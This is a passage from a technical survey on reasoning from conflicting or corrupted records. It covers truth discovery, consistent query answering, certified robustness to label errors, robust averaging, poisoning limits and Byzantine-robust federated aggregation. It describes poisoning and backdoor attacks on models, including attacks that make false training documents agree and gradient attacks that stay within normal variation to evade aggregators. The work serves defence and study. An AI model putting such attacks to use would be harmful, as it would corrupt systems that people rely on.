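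Detecting a copied falsehood requires knowing that it is false, though, so the problem is still circular. In the example with 100 questions, an algorithm that starts by assuming the majority is right would count 20 shared "errors" between the two honest sources and might classify them as the copiers. Knowing the correct answer to one of the 20 disputed questions would expose the mistake.

Collusion is harder to handle than plagiarism, because colluders can choose when to agree. Suppose two planted sources answer 99 questions correctly and give the same false answer to the hundredth. Three honest sources, each right 80 per cent of the time, contradict them. If the method has estimated the planted sources' accuracy at 99 per cent, their agreement gives odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, for the false answer. The honest sources give odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, for the true one. The method therefore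 assigns the false answer a probability of over 99 per cent, although a simple majority vote would have rejected it by three to two. Copy detection has almost no evidence of the collusion, because the planted sources share only one false answer and the method has accepted it as true.

### Choosing what to assume

The case for benign assumptions is that worst-case assumptions can discard nearly all the information in the records. In the corpus of 1,000 questions, a typical majority of 71 to 30 is stable against 20 alterations. An operator who insists on stability against 30,300 alterations would have to abstain on every question, even though independent errors would probably leave all 1,000 answers correct. Ordinary mistakes can also be fairly harmless. In the test-set study, removing or correcting the wrong labels that had been found did not change the models' relative rankings.

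That reassurance does not apply when someone gains from a particular error, because rankings average over thousands of cases and an attacker may care about only one. Wrong labels at a rate of 3.3 per cent did not change the rankings, but Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with documents that made up a far smaller share of their corpus.

The two assumptions can be combined. Suppose each record in the 1,000-question corpus independently has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and an adversary may then alter ten more. A question the adversary chose in advance is safe about 98.5 per cent of the time, because at least 41 of its 101 records would already have to be wrong for ten changes to reverse it. If the adversary can first see which records are wrong and doesn't mind which question it reverses, it will have about 15 of the 1,000 to choose from. Anyone using even a mostly benign model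 therefore has to specify whether the adversary picks the question before or after seeing the errors.

When errors are accidental, the weakest assumption is often that sources make them independently. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines, which both spread across many web sources. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) examines data from two domains that its researchers expected to be fairly clean. They found a surprising amount of inconsistency and many poor sources, and existing methods for resolving the conflicts left clear room for improvement.

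Shared origins make a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose the 101 records on each question come from only five independent origins, each with about a fifth of the records and a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. The expected share of wrong records is the same as before, but the majority is now wrong whenever at least three origins are. This happens on about 163 of the 1,000 questions, compared with an expected 0.013 if the records were independent. If all 101 records come from one origin, the majority is wrong on about 300 questions. Although these errors are accidental, a budget that treats the records as independent will fail as badly as it would against a modest attack. The budget has to count origins, because one mistake at an origin corrupts every record copied from it.

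## What can be concluded when records contradict each other?

Weighing sources by their reliability requires assumptions about how they make mistakes. Database researchers use a method called consistent query answering to draw conclusions from contradictory records without judging which source is right. They consider every minimal way of removing the contradictions and accept a conclusion only if it holds in all of them. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* traces the method to a 1999 paper by Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki.

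### Accepting what every repair supports

A database usually comes with rules that its records must obey, such as "each drug has only one maximum dose". If the records break a rule, the database is inconsistent. A repair is a consistent version of the database that differs from the original as little as possible. *Exchange-Repairs* (2015) defines subset repairs, which only delete records, superset repairs, which only add them, and a general kind that may do both. Adding a record helps when one is missing, such as when a prescription refers to a drug that is not in the drug list. When two records can't both be true, deleting is enough. *A SAT-based System for Consistent Query Answering* (2019) describes subset repairs as the most studied kind.

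Deleting "as little as possible" means that restoring any deleted record would break a rule, so a repair need not make the fewest deletions. If a hundred separately stored records give a maximum dose of 40 mg and one gives 80 mg, deleting either the hundred or the one produces a repair.

Suppose two sources describe the same drug. Both list it as a treatment for migraine, but one gives a maximum dose of 40 mg and the other 80 mg. There are two repairs, one without the 80 mg record and one without the 40 mg record. The standard, cautious rule accepts whatever holds in both repairs. A more cautious rule accepts only what follows from the intersection of the repairs, meaning the records they all contain. A permissive rule accepts anything that holds in at least one repair.

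| Conclusion | Cautious: every repair | More cautious: intersection | Permissive: some repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug treats migraine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The maximum dose is 40 mg | No | No | Yes |
| The maximum dose is 80 mg | No | No | Yes |
| The maximum dose is at most 80 mg | Yes | No | Yes |

The two cautious rules differ in the last row. Each repair contains a dose of at most 80 mg, so that upper limit is certain even though the dose isn't. The intersection contains no dose record, so nothing about the dose follows from it. The permissive rule accepts both 40 mg and 80 mg, which contradict each other, so it is better suited to listing possibilities than to making decisions.

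A doctor should not read "at most 80 mg" as permission to prescribe 80 mg, which is twice the limit in one of the repairs. A dose of up to 40 mg is within the limit in both repairs, and a dose above 80 mg exceeds it in both. Whether a dose above 40 mg and up to 80 mg is within the limit depends on which repair is correct. These conclusions assume that one of the two sources is right. If the true maximum is 20 mg, the conclusion that 40 mg is within the limit is false and unsafe to act on.

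The number of repairs grows very fast with the number of conflicts. If fifty drugs each have two conflicting doses, there are 2⁵⁰ repairs, or about 1.1 quadrillion. *A SAT-based System for Consistent Query Answering* places problems under the cautious rule in a class called coNP when the rules on the data forbid certain combinations of records and the question is whether records matching a fixed pattern exist. One repair in which the conclusion fails is enough to refute it, and a computer can check that counterexample quickly. Showing that no counterexample exists can be much harder, and for some questions every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

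Many questions are easier to answer. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* describes how to rewrite a question so that a computer can answer it from the inconsistent database, without constructing any repairs. For example, to find every drug whose maximum dose is certainly at most 80 mg, the computer can make one pass through the database and select the drugs that have at least one dose record and none above 80 mg.

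The other two rules are always fast under the same conditions. The most cautious rule uses only the intersection of the repairs, which is what remains after removing every record that takes part in a conflict. It discards some conclusions that the standard rule can justify, such as the upper limit on the dose. The permissive rule requires only a search for a small set of compatible records that supports the conclusion, because any such set is part of some repair.

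### A planted record that nothing contradicts

Now suppose an attacker adds a false record stating that the drug is safe in pregnancy, and no other record mentions pregnancy. The new record violates no constraint, so it belongs to both repairs and to their intersection, and all three rules accept it. The false claim has the same status as the drug's use, which two sources support, and a higher status than either dose.

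Agreement among repairs therefore does not protect against false records that no other record contradicts. The more cautious rule doesn't help either, because it discards only disputed records.

Suppose an honest record contradicts the false one by warning against taking the drug in pregnancy. At least one repair keeps that warning, no matter how many false records the attacker inserts, so the claim that the drug is safe can't become certain. The cautious rule is therefore valid against any number of insertions as long as the warning stays in the database. It has no tolerance for deletion, because removing that one record makes the false claim certain. The protection against insertions would also be lost if repairs were defined by the fewest deletions, because two planted records would then be enough to remove the single warning, as in a majority vote.

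The cautious rule makes true conclusions easy to suppress. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* notes that adding information can remove answers that were previously consistent. An attacker who inserts one record denying that the drug treats migraine makes its use uncertain, even though two sources support it. By comparison, the vote of five records against two would have the same outcome after two such insertions. An operator who uses the cautious rule has to accept many more abstentions, but the number of records alone never decides a disputed question.

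### Predictions that hold in every possible world

*Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from database queries to machine learning. In the paper's setting, each record with missing or doubtful values comes with a list of candidate versions. Choosing one version of every record gives a complete corpus, called a possible world. A prediction is certain if the learning procedure would give the same answer after training on every possible world. The definition assumes that the labels are correct and that each list includes the true version.

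If each of the *N* records in a corpus has *M* versions, there are *M*^*N* possible worlds, or ways to choose one version of every record. For most kinds of model, the only known general approach is to train on every world, which is infeasible for even a hundred doubtful records. Karlaš and colleagues found a faster method for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict the most common label among the most similar stored records.

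With two possible labels, say "cheap" and "expensive", checking whether "cheap" is certain takes one carefully chosen world:

1. For every record labelled "expensive", choose the version most similar to the new case.
2. For every record labelled "cheap", choose the version least similar to it.
3. Run the classifier on the resulting corpus.

In this world, "expensive" has its best chance of winning, because every choice either brings a supporting record closer or moves an opposing one away. If "cheap" still wins, it wins in every other world too. The computation grows only in proportion to *N* × *M*, apart from a little extra work to find the nearest records.

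The shortcut fails with three or more labels, because a label can win when its rivals split the vote. Suppose "expensive" has three of the seven nearest neighbours, "cheap" has two and "mid-priced" has two. Moving the mid-priced records away may let in two more cheap ones, and "cheap" then wins by four to three. A slower method handles any number of labels and also counts how many worlds support each answer. In the simplest case, with a single nearest neighbour, it sorts all the versions of all the records by similarity and calculates how many worlds make each version the nearest. For version *j* of record *i*, that number is

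∏ α_{*ij*}[*n*], multiplied over every record *n* other than *i*,

where α_{*ij*}[*n*] is the number of versions of record *n* that are less similar to the new case.

Karlaš and colleagues work through an example with three records, each in two versions, which gives eight possible worlds. Records A and B are labelled "expensive" and record C is labelled "cheap". The version most similar to the new case is C₂, followed by A₂ and then C₁, while A₁ and both versions of B are further away. C₂ is the nearest neighbour in the four worlds that contain it. In the other four, A₂ is nearest in the two that contain it, and C₁ is nearest in the two that contain A₁. The prediction for the new case is therefore "cheap" in six worlds and "expensive" in two, so "cheap" isn't certain, but it is likely if all worlds are equally probable.

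The example also shows which records are worth checking. If someone checks record A and finds that A₁ is the true version, "cheap" becomes certain. Checking B can't change anything, because neither of its versions is ever the nearest.

### Deciding which records to check

Karlaš and colleagues built a cleaning method called CPClean on this observation. It keeps a validation set of complete examples that are not used in training. At each step, a person checks the doubtful record that CPClean estimates would most reduce uncertainty about the predictions on that set. The method stops when all of those predictions are certain. Every remaining world then gives the same validation accuracy as the true one, so further checking cannot change it.

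The researchers tested CPClean with three nearest neighbours on four datasets. In one, a dataset of baby products, some brands were already missing, and the researchers filled them in by searching the web. They removed values from the other three, mostly in the columns that mattered most for accuracy. The table compares CPClean with a default treatment that replaces each missing value with the column's average or most common value. "Gap closed" is the share of the accuracy lost under the default treatment that CPClean recovered.

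| Dataset | Accuracy with true values | Accuracy with default filling | Incomplete records checked before stopping | Gap closed | Gap closed after checking 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products | 66.8% | 58.9% | 64% | 99% | 72% |
| Supreme | 96.8% | 87.7% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank | 64.3% | 55.8% | 93% | 102% | 52% |
| Puma | 79.4% | 74.7% | 63% | 102% | 40% |

CPClean did much better than HoloClean, an automatic system that fills each gap with its most probable value, regardless of how the data will be used. HoloClean recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy further on two of the datasets. However, HoloClean had no human help, so it is fairer to compare CPClean with checking records in random order. On the bank data, checking half of the incomplete records recovered about 65 per cent of the lost accuracy in random order and almost all of it in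 the order CPClean chose.

Full certainty required a lot of checking on three of the four datasets, and on the bank data it required checking nearly everything. The proof also assumes that the true value of a missing number is among its candidates, and the experiment did not strictly meet this assumption. The candidates were five values taken from the number's column, such as the minimum, the mean and the maximum, so the true number was often not among them. The researchers simulated a human check by picking the candidate closest to the truth. The good results are therefore evidence that the method works when the assumption is roughly right, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

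A certain prediction is stable across all possible worlds, but it can still be wrong. Even with every true value in place, the classifier was wrong about a third of the baby products. False records like the planted one about pregnancy can also occur here, and if a false record has only one candidate version, every possible world contains it.

### The range of models that a corpus could have produced

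The worst case is easy to find for nearest-neighbour classifiers because each record votes separately. In linear regression, every record affects the whole model, but the effect of changing a label is still simple. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) use this in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* to calculate how far a prediction could move. They use the term "dataset multiplicity" for the existence of many plausible versions of a corpus.

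In one example, a company trains a model on its current salaries to set new employees' pay. It suspects that discrimination has left each woman's salary up to $10,000 too low, but it can't tell which salaries are affected. The model's output for a new employee is $73,000. Across all the corrected versions of the data, the output ranges from $68,000 to $83,000.

It may seem odd that raising salaries in the corpus can lower a prediction. The explanation is that a linear regression prediction is a weighted sum of the labels,

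*ŷ* = *z*₁*y*₁ + *z*₂*y*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*y*ₙ,

where the weights *z* depend on the descriptions of the employees and not on their salaries. Some weights can be negative, because lifting one end of a fitted line may tilt the other end down. Suppose three women in the corpus have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 for a particular new employee. Raising the first two salaries by $10,000 each increases the prediction by $8,000, and raising the third reduces it by $2,000. If at most one salary is wrong, the prediction can rise by at most $5,000.

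This gives an exact answer without trying every combination. The greatest increase that *k* wrong labels could cause in the prediction is the sum of the *k* largest increases that individual labels could cause. The greatest decrease is calculated the same way. For a classifier with two classes, the prediction is robust if neither change moves it across the boundary between the classes.

Meyer and colleagues applied the method to predicting decisions on home loans, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, and distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s. The table gives the percentage of test predictions that no choice of wrong labels could change.

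| Labels that may be wrong | Home loans | Income | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| 1% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 84.4% |
| 3% | 16.2% | 12.1% | 38.8% |
| 6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 7.0% |

Widely used test sets have an estimated average error rate of about 3 per cent. At that rate, seven in eight income predictions could change if the errors fell on the labels where they would do the most harm. Accidental errors would rarely fall that way, but someone who doesn't know what caused the errors has no proof that any of those predictions would stay the same.

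Narrower assumptions about what caused the errors make many more predictions robust. If any 12 per cent of the income labels may be wrong, no prediction stays the same under every possible correction. If the only possible errors are white people wrongly recorded as having the higher income, over 60 per cent of predictions do. If the only possible errors are Black people wrongly recorded as having the lower income, over 95 per cent do, but fewer than 2 per cent of the records describe Black people, so there are few labels to change. The assumptions that women are underpaid and that men are overpaid describe the same pay gap but allow different corrections to the data. Choosing between them is partly a moral and social judgement, and it affects whose predictions count as reliable. When any label could be wrong, predictions for men were consistently more robust than those for women in four of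 the five US states examined, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

The exact method requires the descriptions to be correct. If an employee's years of experience may also be wrong, the weights change and the simple sum no longer works. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) handles errors in both descriptions and labels by calculating a region that contains every model the possible corpora could produce. Its method, Zorro, runs the training procedure on all the corpora at once, with symbols in place of the uncertain values.

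The choice of region affects how precise the conclusions can be. Suppose uncertainty about one record makes a model's first weight 1 + *e* and its second 1 − *e*, where *e* can be anything from −1 to 1. The weights always sum to 2, but a method that stores a separate range for each, 0 to 2, can show only that the sum lies between 0 and 4. Zorro uses shapes called zonotopes, which preserve the connection between the weights by keeping shared symbols such as *e*.

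Each step of training multiplies symbols together, and the expressions soon become too large to handle. Zorro replaces the products with simpler expressions that cover at least the same range, then merges symbols to limit their number. Careless simplification makes the resulting region of models grow at every step without settling. Zhu and colleagues designed the merging so that ridge regression, a version of linear regression that keeps the weights small, always has a stable region that they can calculate directly. They prove that this region contains every possible model. It may also contain models that no possible corpus would produce, so Zorro can fail to certify a safe prediction.

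Zhu and colleagues compared Zorro with a method from Meyer and colleagues that stores separate ranges, using data on cars' fuel consumption and medical insurance charges. When the uncertain labels could vary widely, the method with separate ranges certified few predictions, while Zorro still certified all of them. Meyer and colleagues also have an exact method for label errors that doesn't have this weakness, but it must repeat the calculation for each new case. Zorro certified fewer predictions when the cars' recorded weights were uncertain instead of the labels. None of these methods applies to models more complicated than linear ones.

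Both teams also found that keeping a model's weights smaller makes its predictions more robust, at some cost in accuracy.

### What language models learn from contradictory documents

Developers train one language model on all the web's contradictions at once, rather than a separate model on each possible version of the web. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that pretraining raises the probability of whatever text is in the corpus, typically without regard to where or when it originated.

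Frequency is therefore the natural starting point. Suppose 70 per cent of documents about the drug give its maximum dose as 40 mg and 30 per cent give 80 mg. If *p* is the probability that the model assigns to 40 mg, training tries to minimise

−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log (1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. A model that fits the documents perfectly would reproduce their proportions. If it always gives its most probable answer, it gives 40 mg, as a majority vote would. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it gives 80 mg three times in ten. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* describes both kinds of behaviour. An attacker who publishes enough copies of a false dose can influence either.

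Models might do better than this if the truth were easier to learn than errors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so that neither was more frequent. In one corpus the errors were random. In another they all followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem.

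Earlier studies usually compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong one, which Krestnikov shows is misleading. If half the records in a corpus are correct and the other half are divided equally among ten errors, a model that merely copies these frequencies will give the correct answer ten times the probability of any one error. He therefore measured the correct answer's share of the total probability given to it and all possible errors, which is 50 per cent for such a model.

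With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent. The single-error comparison made the same model look much better, with the correct answer ahead on 87.4 per cent of problems. With a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent after allowing for differences in length, so the model showed no preference for correct answers. Smaller models scored below 50 per cent even with random errors, but they did not necessarily favour false ones, because small models also assign probability to answers that never occur in the corpus.

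Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and varied how the false answer in the corpus was chosen from a list of possible ones. When the models could learn the selection pattern, the correct share fell from about 55% to 43%. The models still assigned the correct answer a higher probability than the false one that was chosen.

These results come from small models trained on artificial problems, reported in a preprint by one researcher, who withdrew the main argument of an earlier version after finding that it depended on the misleading comparison. In one unexplained exception, the correct answer scored 55.6 per cent against a simple false rule. Still, the main contrast suggests that scattered errors leave the truth with a modest advantage, which an attacker can remove by making all the false documents agree.

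Source labels on documents could help if models learned which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that models can learn this without any special training method. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz is Cleopatra", and question-and-answer pairs gave facts about the person behind the alias. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source labels. Definitions with the first label always agreed with the question-and-answer pairs, while those with the second never did.

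The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with the same two labels but no questions. All the new definitions were correct. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better if their definitions carried the reliable source's label. The difference was small but held across 20 repetitions. Because the labels were random strings, the model could only have learned what they indicated during the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changes how the model learns in the second.

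The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. However, it largely depended on the person's name coming last in the definition, and it disappeared when the model processed the whole corpus in each training step instead of small batches. The researchers could not explain why, on one test, definitions with a label the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable label. They used only artificial data, so it is uncertain how much a similar effect shapes models trained on real web pages.

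Even where it works, the effect depends on how reliable a source appears, meaning how well it agrees with the rest of the corpus. If most of the corpus repeats a conspiracy theory, sources that repeat it will seem reliable, a risk that Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise themselves. Style may also matter. Krestnikov cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues in which models faced with conflicting knowledge followed the more formal and polished text, a style that an attacker can easily imitate. Developers also cannot count on a model to resolve a conflict when it is given both sources, since no model tested in *The SMeL Test* (2025) consistently relied on the trustworthy one.

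A good reputation can also make a source more dangerous, as it did with the colluding sources that lied on only one question in a hundred. In one version of the alias experiment, the first label was right about 95 per cent of the time and the second was wrong about 95 per cent of the time. The model absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true ones from the usually unreliable source.

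## How many corrupted records can robust averaging withstand?

When conflicting records are numbers, a system can combine them instead of choosing between them, usually by taking an average. Suppose ten people measure the same table in centimetres, and one of them writes 120.00 without its decimal point. The sorted readings are

118, 119, 119, 120, 120, 120, 121, 121, 122, 12,000.

Their mean is 1,308, far from every reading. The median is the middle of the sorted list. Here it is 120, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. A trimmed mean discards equal numbers of the smallest and largest values and averages the rest. Discarding the 118 and the 12,000 gives 120.25.

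The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of records that an adversary must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. One record is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows. This trimmed mean withstands one bad reading in ten but not two. If the 122 were also recorded as 12,000, the trimmed mean would be 1,605. The median withstands four bad readings in ten, and its breakdown point is one half. No reasonable estimator does better, because an adversary who controls half the records can replace them with a shifted copy of the uncorrupted half, and nothing in the corpus shows which half is the original.

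The median also has a simple certificate that requires no assumption about how people measure tables. Each altered record can move the median by at most one place along the sorted list. So if at most two of the ten readings are wrong, the median of the correct readings must lie between 119.5 (two places down) and 121 (two places up).

### What the honest records must look like

Most theory concerns the true average behind the records, not just the median of a clean corpus, and estimating it requires assumptions. Huber contamination, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, treats each record as honest with probability 1 − ε and otherwise drawn from a distribution that the adversary chooses without seeing the honest records. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) mostly uses a harsher model, the counterpart of nasty noise, in which the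 adversary can also remove honest records.

Even the milder adversary causes an error that more data can't remove. Suppose honest readings follow a bell curve and a tenth of all records are corrupt. The adversary can choose its records so that two bell curves with centres 0.28 standard deviations apart produce the same mixture of honest and corrupt records. Any estimate will then be at least 0.14 standard deviations from one of the two centres. The median's worst error in a very large corpus is also 0.14 standard deviations, so no other method has a smaller worst-case error for a single quantity.

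The unavoidable error is larger if honest records may include rare extreme values. Suppose 1 per cent of honest records lie ten standard deviations from the rest. They shift the average by 0.1 standard deviations, and an adversary who can corrupt 1 per cent of the records can remove them all. The remaining corpus looks just like one in which such values never occur.

### Why many dimensions are harder

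A record in machine learning is usually a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The number of entries is its dimension, *d*. If the average is estimated by taking the median of each entry separately, small errors add up. When every entry is off by 0.14 standard deviations, the straight-line distance from the true average is 0.14√*d* standard deviations, which is 14 for 10,000 entries and over 4,000 for a billion. In general, the error can grow in proportion to ε√*d*. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, can err just as badly.

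Discarding distant records doesn't solve the problem, because when records have many dimensions, every honest record is far from the centre. If a record has 10,000 entries that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, it typically lies about 100 from the centre. An adversary can put its records at the same distance, all in one direction. If they make up a tenth of the corpus, they move the mean by about 10, though none of them is unusually far from the centre.

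Statisticians have long known of a better estimator, the Tukey median, whose error on bell-shaped data does not grow with the dimension. But it must account for every possible direction, and computing it is intractable in general.

### Filtering out a conspiracy

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found an efficient alternative, called filtering, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). It works because outliers that point in many different directions mostly cancel out. Outliers can move the mean far only if they point in a similar direction, and then the records vary too much in that direction. In the example with 10,000 entries, the variance along the adversary's direction is about 900, compared with 1 for honest records.

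Filtering repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the mean of the remaining records and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest records would produce, return the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the mean along that direction, and square the distance.
4. Among the fraction ε of records with the largest squared distances, remove each with a probability proportional to its squared distance. Then start again.

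The method removes some honest records too, but on average it removes at least as many corrupt ones. The corrupt records that remain do little harm, because shifting the mean far would visibly increase the variance. Every pass removes at least one record, so the process ends.

The error of robust averaging depends on what we assume about the honest records. The table gives the bounds that Diakonikolas and Kane report for small ε, in units of the honest standard deviation, with the value for ε = 1 per cent in parentheses. The bounds leave out constant factors, which could make the real limits several times larger.

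| Assumption about honest records | Smallest possible error | Error of an efficient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, with known variance | ε (0.01) | ε√log(1/ε) (0.02) |
| Extreme values no more common than in a bell curve, known variance | ε√log(1/ε) (0.02) | ε√log(1/ε) (0.02) |
| Only a limit on the variance in each direction | √ε (0.1) | √ε (0.1) |

None of these errors grows with the dimension, but the number of records needed does. With 10,000 dimensions and 1 per cent corruption, achieving the error in the second row requires on the order of 100 million records, and achieving the error in the third requires about a million.

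Efficient methods can often tolerate corruption in only well under half the records. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) presents an estimator with a breakdown point of about 28 per cent for Gaussian data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced the number of records that filtering requires and ran it on data with hundreds of dimensions.

Step 2 resembles a certificate, since anyone can calculate the variance from the corrupted corpus. But a normal variance implies an accurate mean only if the honest records are well behaved, and no one can confirm that from the corpus. The missing constants are a more practical obstacle. Steinhardt and colleagues complain that such work focuses on how errors scale and gives no usable numerical guarantee for a particular dataset.

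### A numerical limit for a trained classifier

Steinhardt and colleagues calculate such a number, a 7 per cent limit for telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They start from the fact that a classifier is trained to minimise its average loss. The loss is a penalty that is never negative and is at least 1 for each wrong classification, so its average is an upper limit on the error rate.

Suppose an attacker adds poisoned records amounting to a fraction ε of the clean corpus. The loss on the clean records alone can't exceed the total loss on clean and poisoned records together. Training makes this total as small as possible, so the total is no higher than it would be for any other model we might pick for comparison. For a comparison model θ, the worst total is easy to calculate, because the attacker can do no better than repeat the one record on which θ does worst:

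*U*(θ) = (average loss of θ on clean records) + ε × (greatest loss of θ on any record the filter accepts).

If a comparison model has an average loss of 0.02 on clean records and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything the filter accepts, 30 per cent poison can raise the error to at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. Without a filter, the poison's contribution could be unlimited.

Every comparison model gives a valid limit, so the researchers search for the one that gives the lowest. Their algorithm alternates between finding the acceptable record that raises the current model's loss most and adjusting the model to that record. The records it finds make up an attack. On the digits, this attack raised the training loss almost exactly to the calculated limit, so no valid limit on that loss could be much lower.

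The same method gave a much less reassuring result for film reviews. Poison amounting to 3 per cent of the clean corpus raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent, even though the filter knew the true centre of each class. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, and the two classes are not far apart. An attacker therefore has many ways to write harmful records that stay close to the centre of their class.

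In practice, a filter has to estimate the class centres from the corpus it is supposed to clean. Part of the filter measures where each record lies along the line between the two centres. A large block of poison in one place pulls the estimated centre of a class towards it, which changes the line's direction. The filter then accepts poison that lies far on the wrong side of the other class. In this way, 30 per cent poison raised the error on the digits to 40 per cent, far above the 7 per cent limit. With 5 per cent poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the filter that estimated the centres.

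Estimating the centres robustly would make them harder for poisoned records to shift. However, poison equal to 30 per cent of the clean corpus makes up 23 per cent of the combined one, and proofs for filtering often hold only for smaller fractions.

The calculation also requires the clean corpus, so it can test a defence on known data before deployment but cannot certify a model already trained on doubtful records. The proof covers only losses without misleading local minima, which rules out neural networks.

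### Combining updates from many participants

Training a neural network also depends on averages. Each small training step follows the average of many gradients, which list a suggested change to each parameter. In distributed training, participants such as hospitals or phones calculate gradients from their own records and send them to a server. A participant that may send anything is called Byzantine, a term from research on unreliable computer networks.

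Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that one participant that can send any value can completely control any fixed weighted average. If nine participants propose to raise a parameter by 1 and the tenth wants to lower it by 10, the tenth can send −109 to make the average −10.

The Krum rule selects a single update that has many close neighbours. With *n* participants of whom *f* may be bad, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest sum. Counting only near neighbours prevents colluders from getting a bad update selected by having some of them send extreme updates to shift the overall average while another submits that average.

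Krum requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, where *f* of the *n* participants are bad. This condition alone would allow 23 bad participants out of 50, but the proof also requires honest updates to agree closely. With 10 bad participants out of 50, an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient must be less than about a twentieth of the gradient's length. That distance grows with the square root of the number of model parameters, and gradients tend to shrink as training nears its end, so a large network may well violate the condition. Each participant can reduce the distance by averaging more records, but making it 20 times smaller takes 400 times as many.

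Many engineers prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust. They measure robustness by the worst possible ratio of a rule's squared error to the variance of the honest updates. With *f* bad participants out of *n*, this ratio is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for any rule, which grows without limit as *f* approaches half of *n*. With 10 bad participants out of 50, the minimum is 0.33. By their formulas, the worst ratio in that case is between 1.5 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum when it averages the best 40 updates. The variance is summed over all parameters, so even a small ratio can allow a large error in a large model.

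Another option is to take the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately. Yin and colleagues analyse both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). Under suitable assumptions, the error from a given share of bad participants halves when each participant averages four times as many records. But both methods can still be inaccurate when there are many parameters. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), they can err by σ√(ε*d*) if the only assumption is a limit on the variance in each direction. For a model with a million parameters, that is a thousand times the achievable error of σ√ε.

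### Attacks that stay within normal variation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. Honest participants' updates differ in every parameter because the participants have different records. The attack shifts many parameters at once, each by an amount within this normal variation, so checks for distant updates or extreme values don't detect it.

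A test of the attack used an image classifier with about a million parameters and 51 participants, about 20 per cent of them corrupt. The classifier lost 66 per cent of its accuracy with Krum, 45 per cent with a trimmed mean, and 52 per cent with Bulyan, which combines the two. It lost only 28 per cent with plain averaging, because the honest majority diluted the attack. Plain averaging is still not a defence, since one participant can control the average by sending an enormous update.

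These results are consistent with the proofs. The attack shifted each parameter by one standard deviation, which over a million parameters adds up to a distance of 1,000 standard deviations. An honest update typically lies about that far from the average, and error bounds that grow with √*d* allow an error of that size.

Filtering can help, because corrupt updates that all shift the same way produce excess variance. But finding the direction of greatest variance is very slow for a large model, and *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) shows that practical versions of filtering methods lose the guarantee that the error won't grow with the dimension.

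The strongest recent defence is RandEigen, which Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) present in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* as the first method to combine that guarantee with a running time nearly proportional to the amount of data. It finds the direction of greatest variance with a fast randomised procedure and stops when the variance stabilises, so it doesn't require an advance estimate of how much honest updates vary. It ran about 15 times faster than earlier filtering with 1,000 parameters, and over 300 times faster with more than 8,000. It countered all ten attacks in the tests, including the one from Choudhary and colleagues, and reduced accuracy by at most 2 per cent when there was no attack.

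The proof covers corruption below one twelfth, though the method also worked in tests at 20 per cent. The proof bounds the error by a multiple of the largest spread among the honest updates in any direction, which can be large when there are few participants. With 50 updates and a million independently noisy parameters, the largest variance is roughly 20,000 times the variance of one parameter, so the error bound is at least 140 times that parameter's standard deviation. This is much less than the factor of 1,000 in the attack by Baruch and colleagues, but still substantial.

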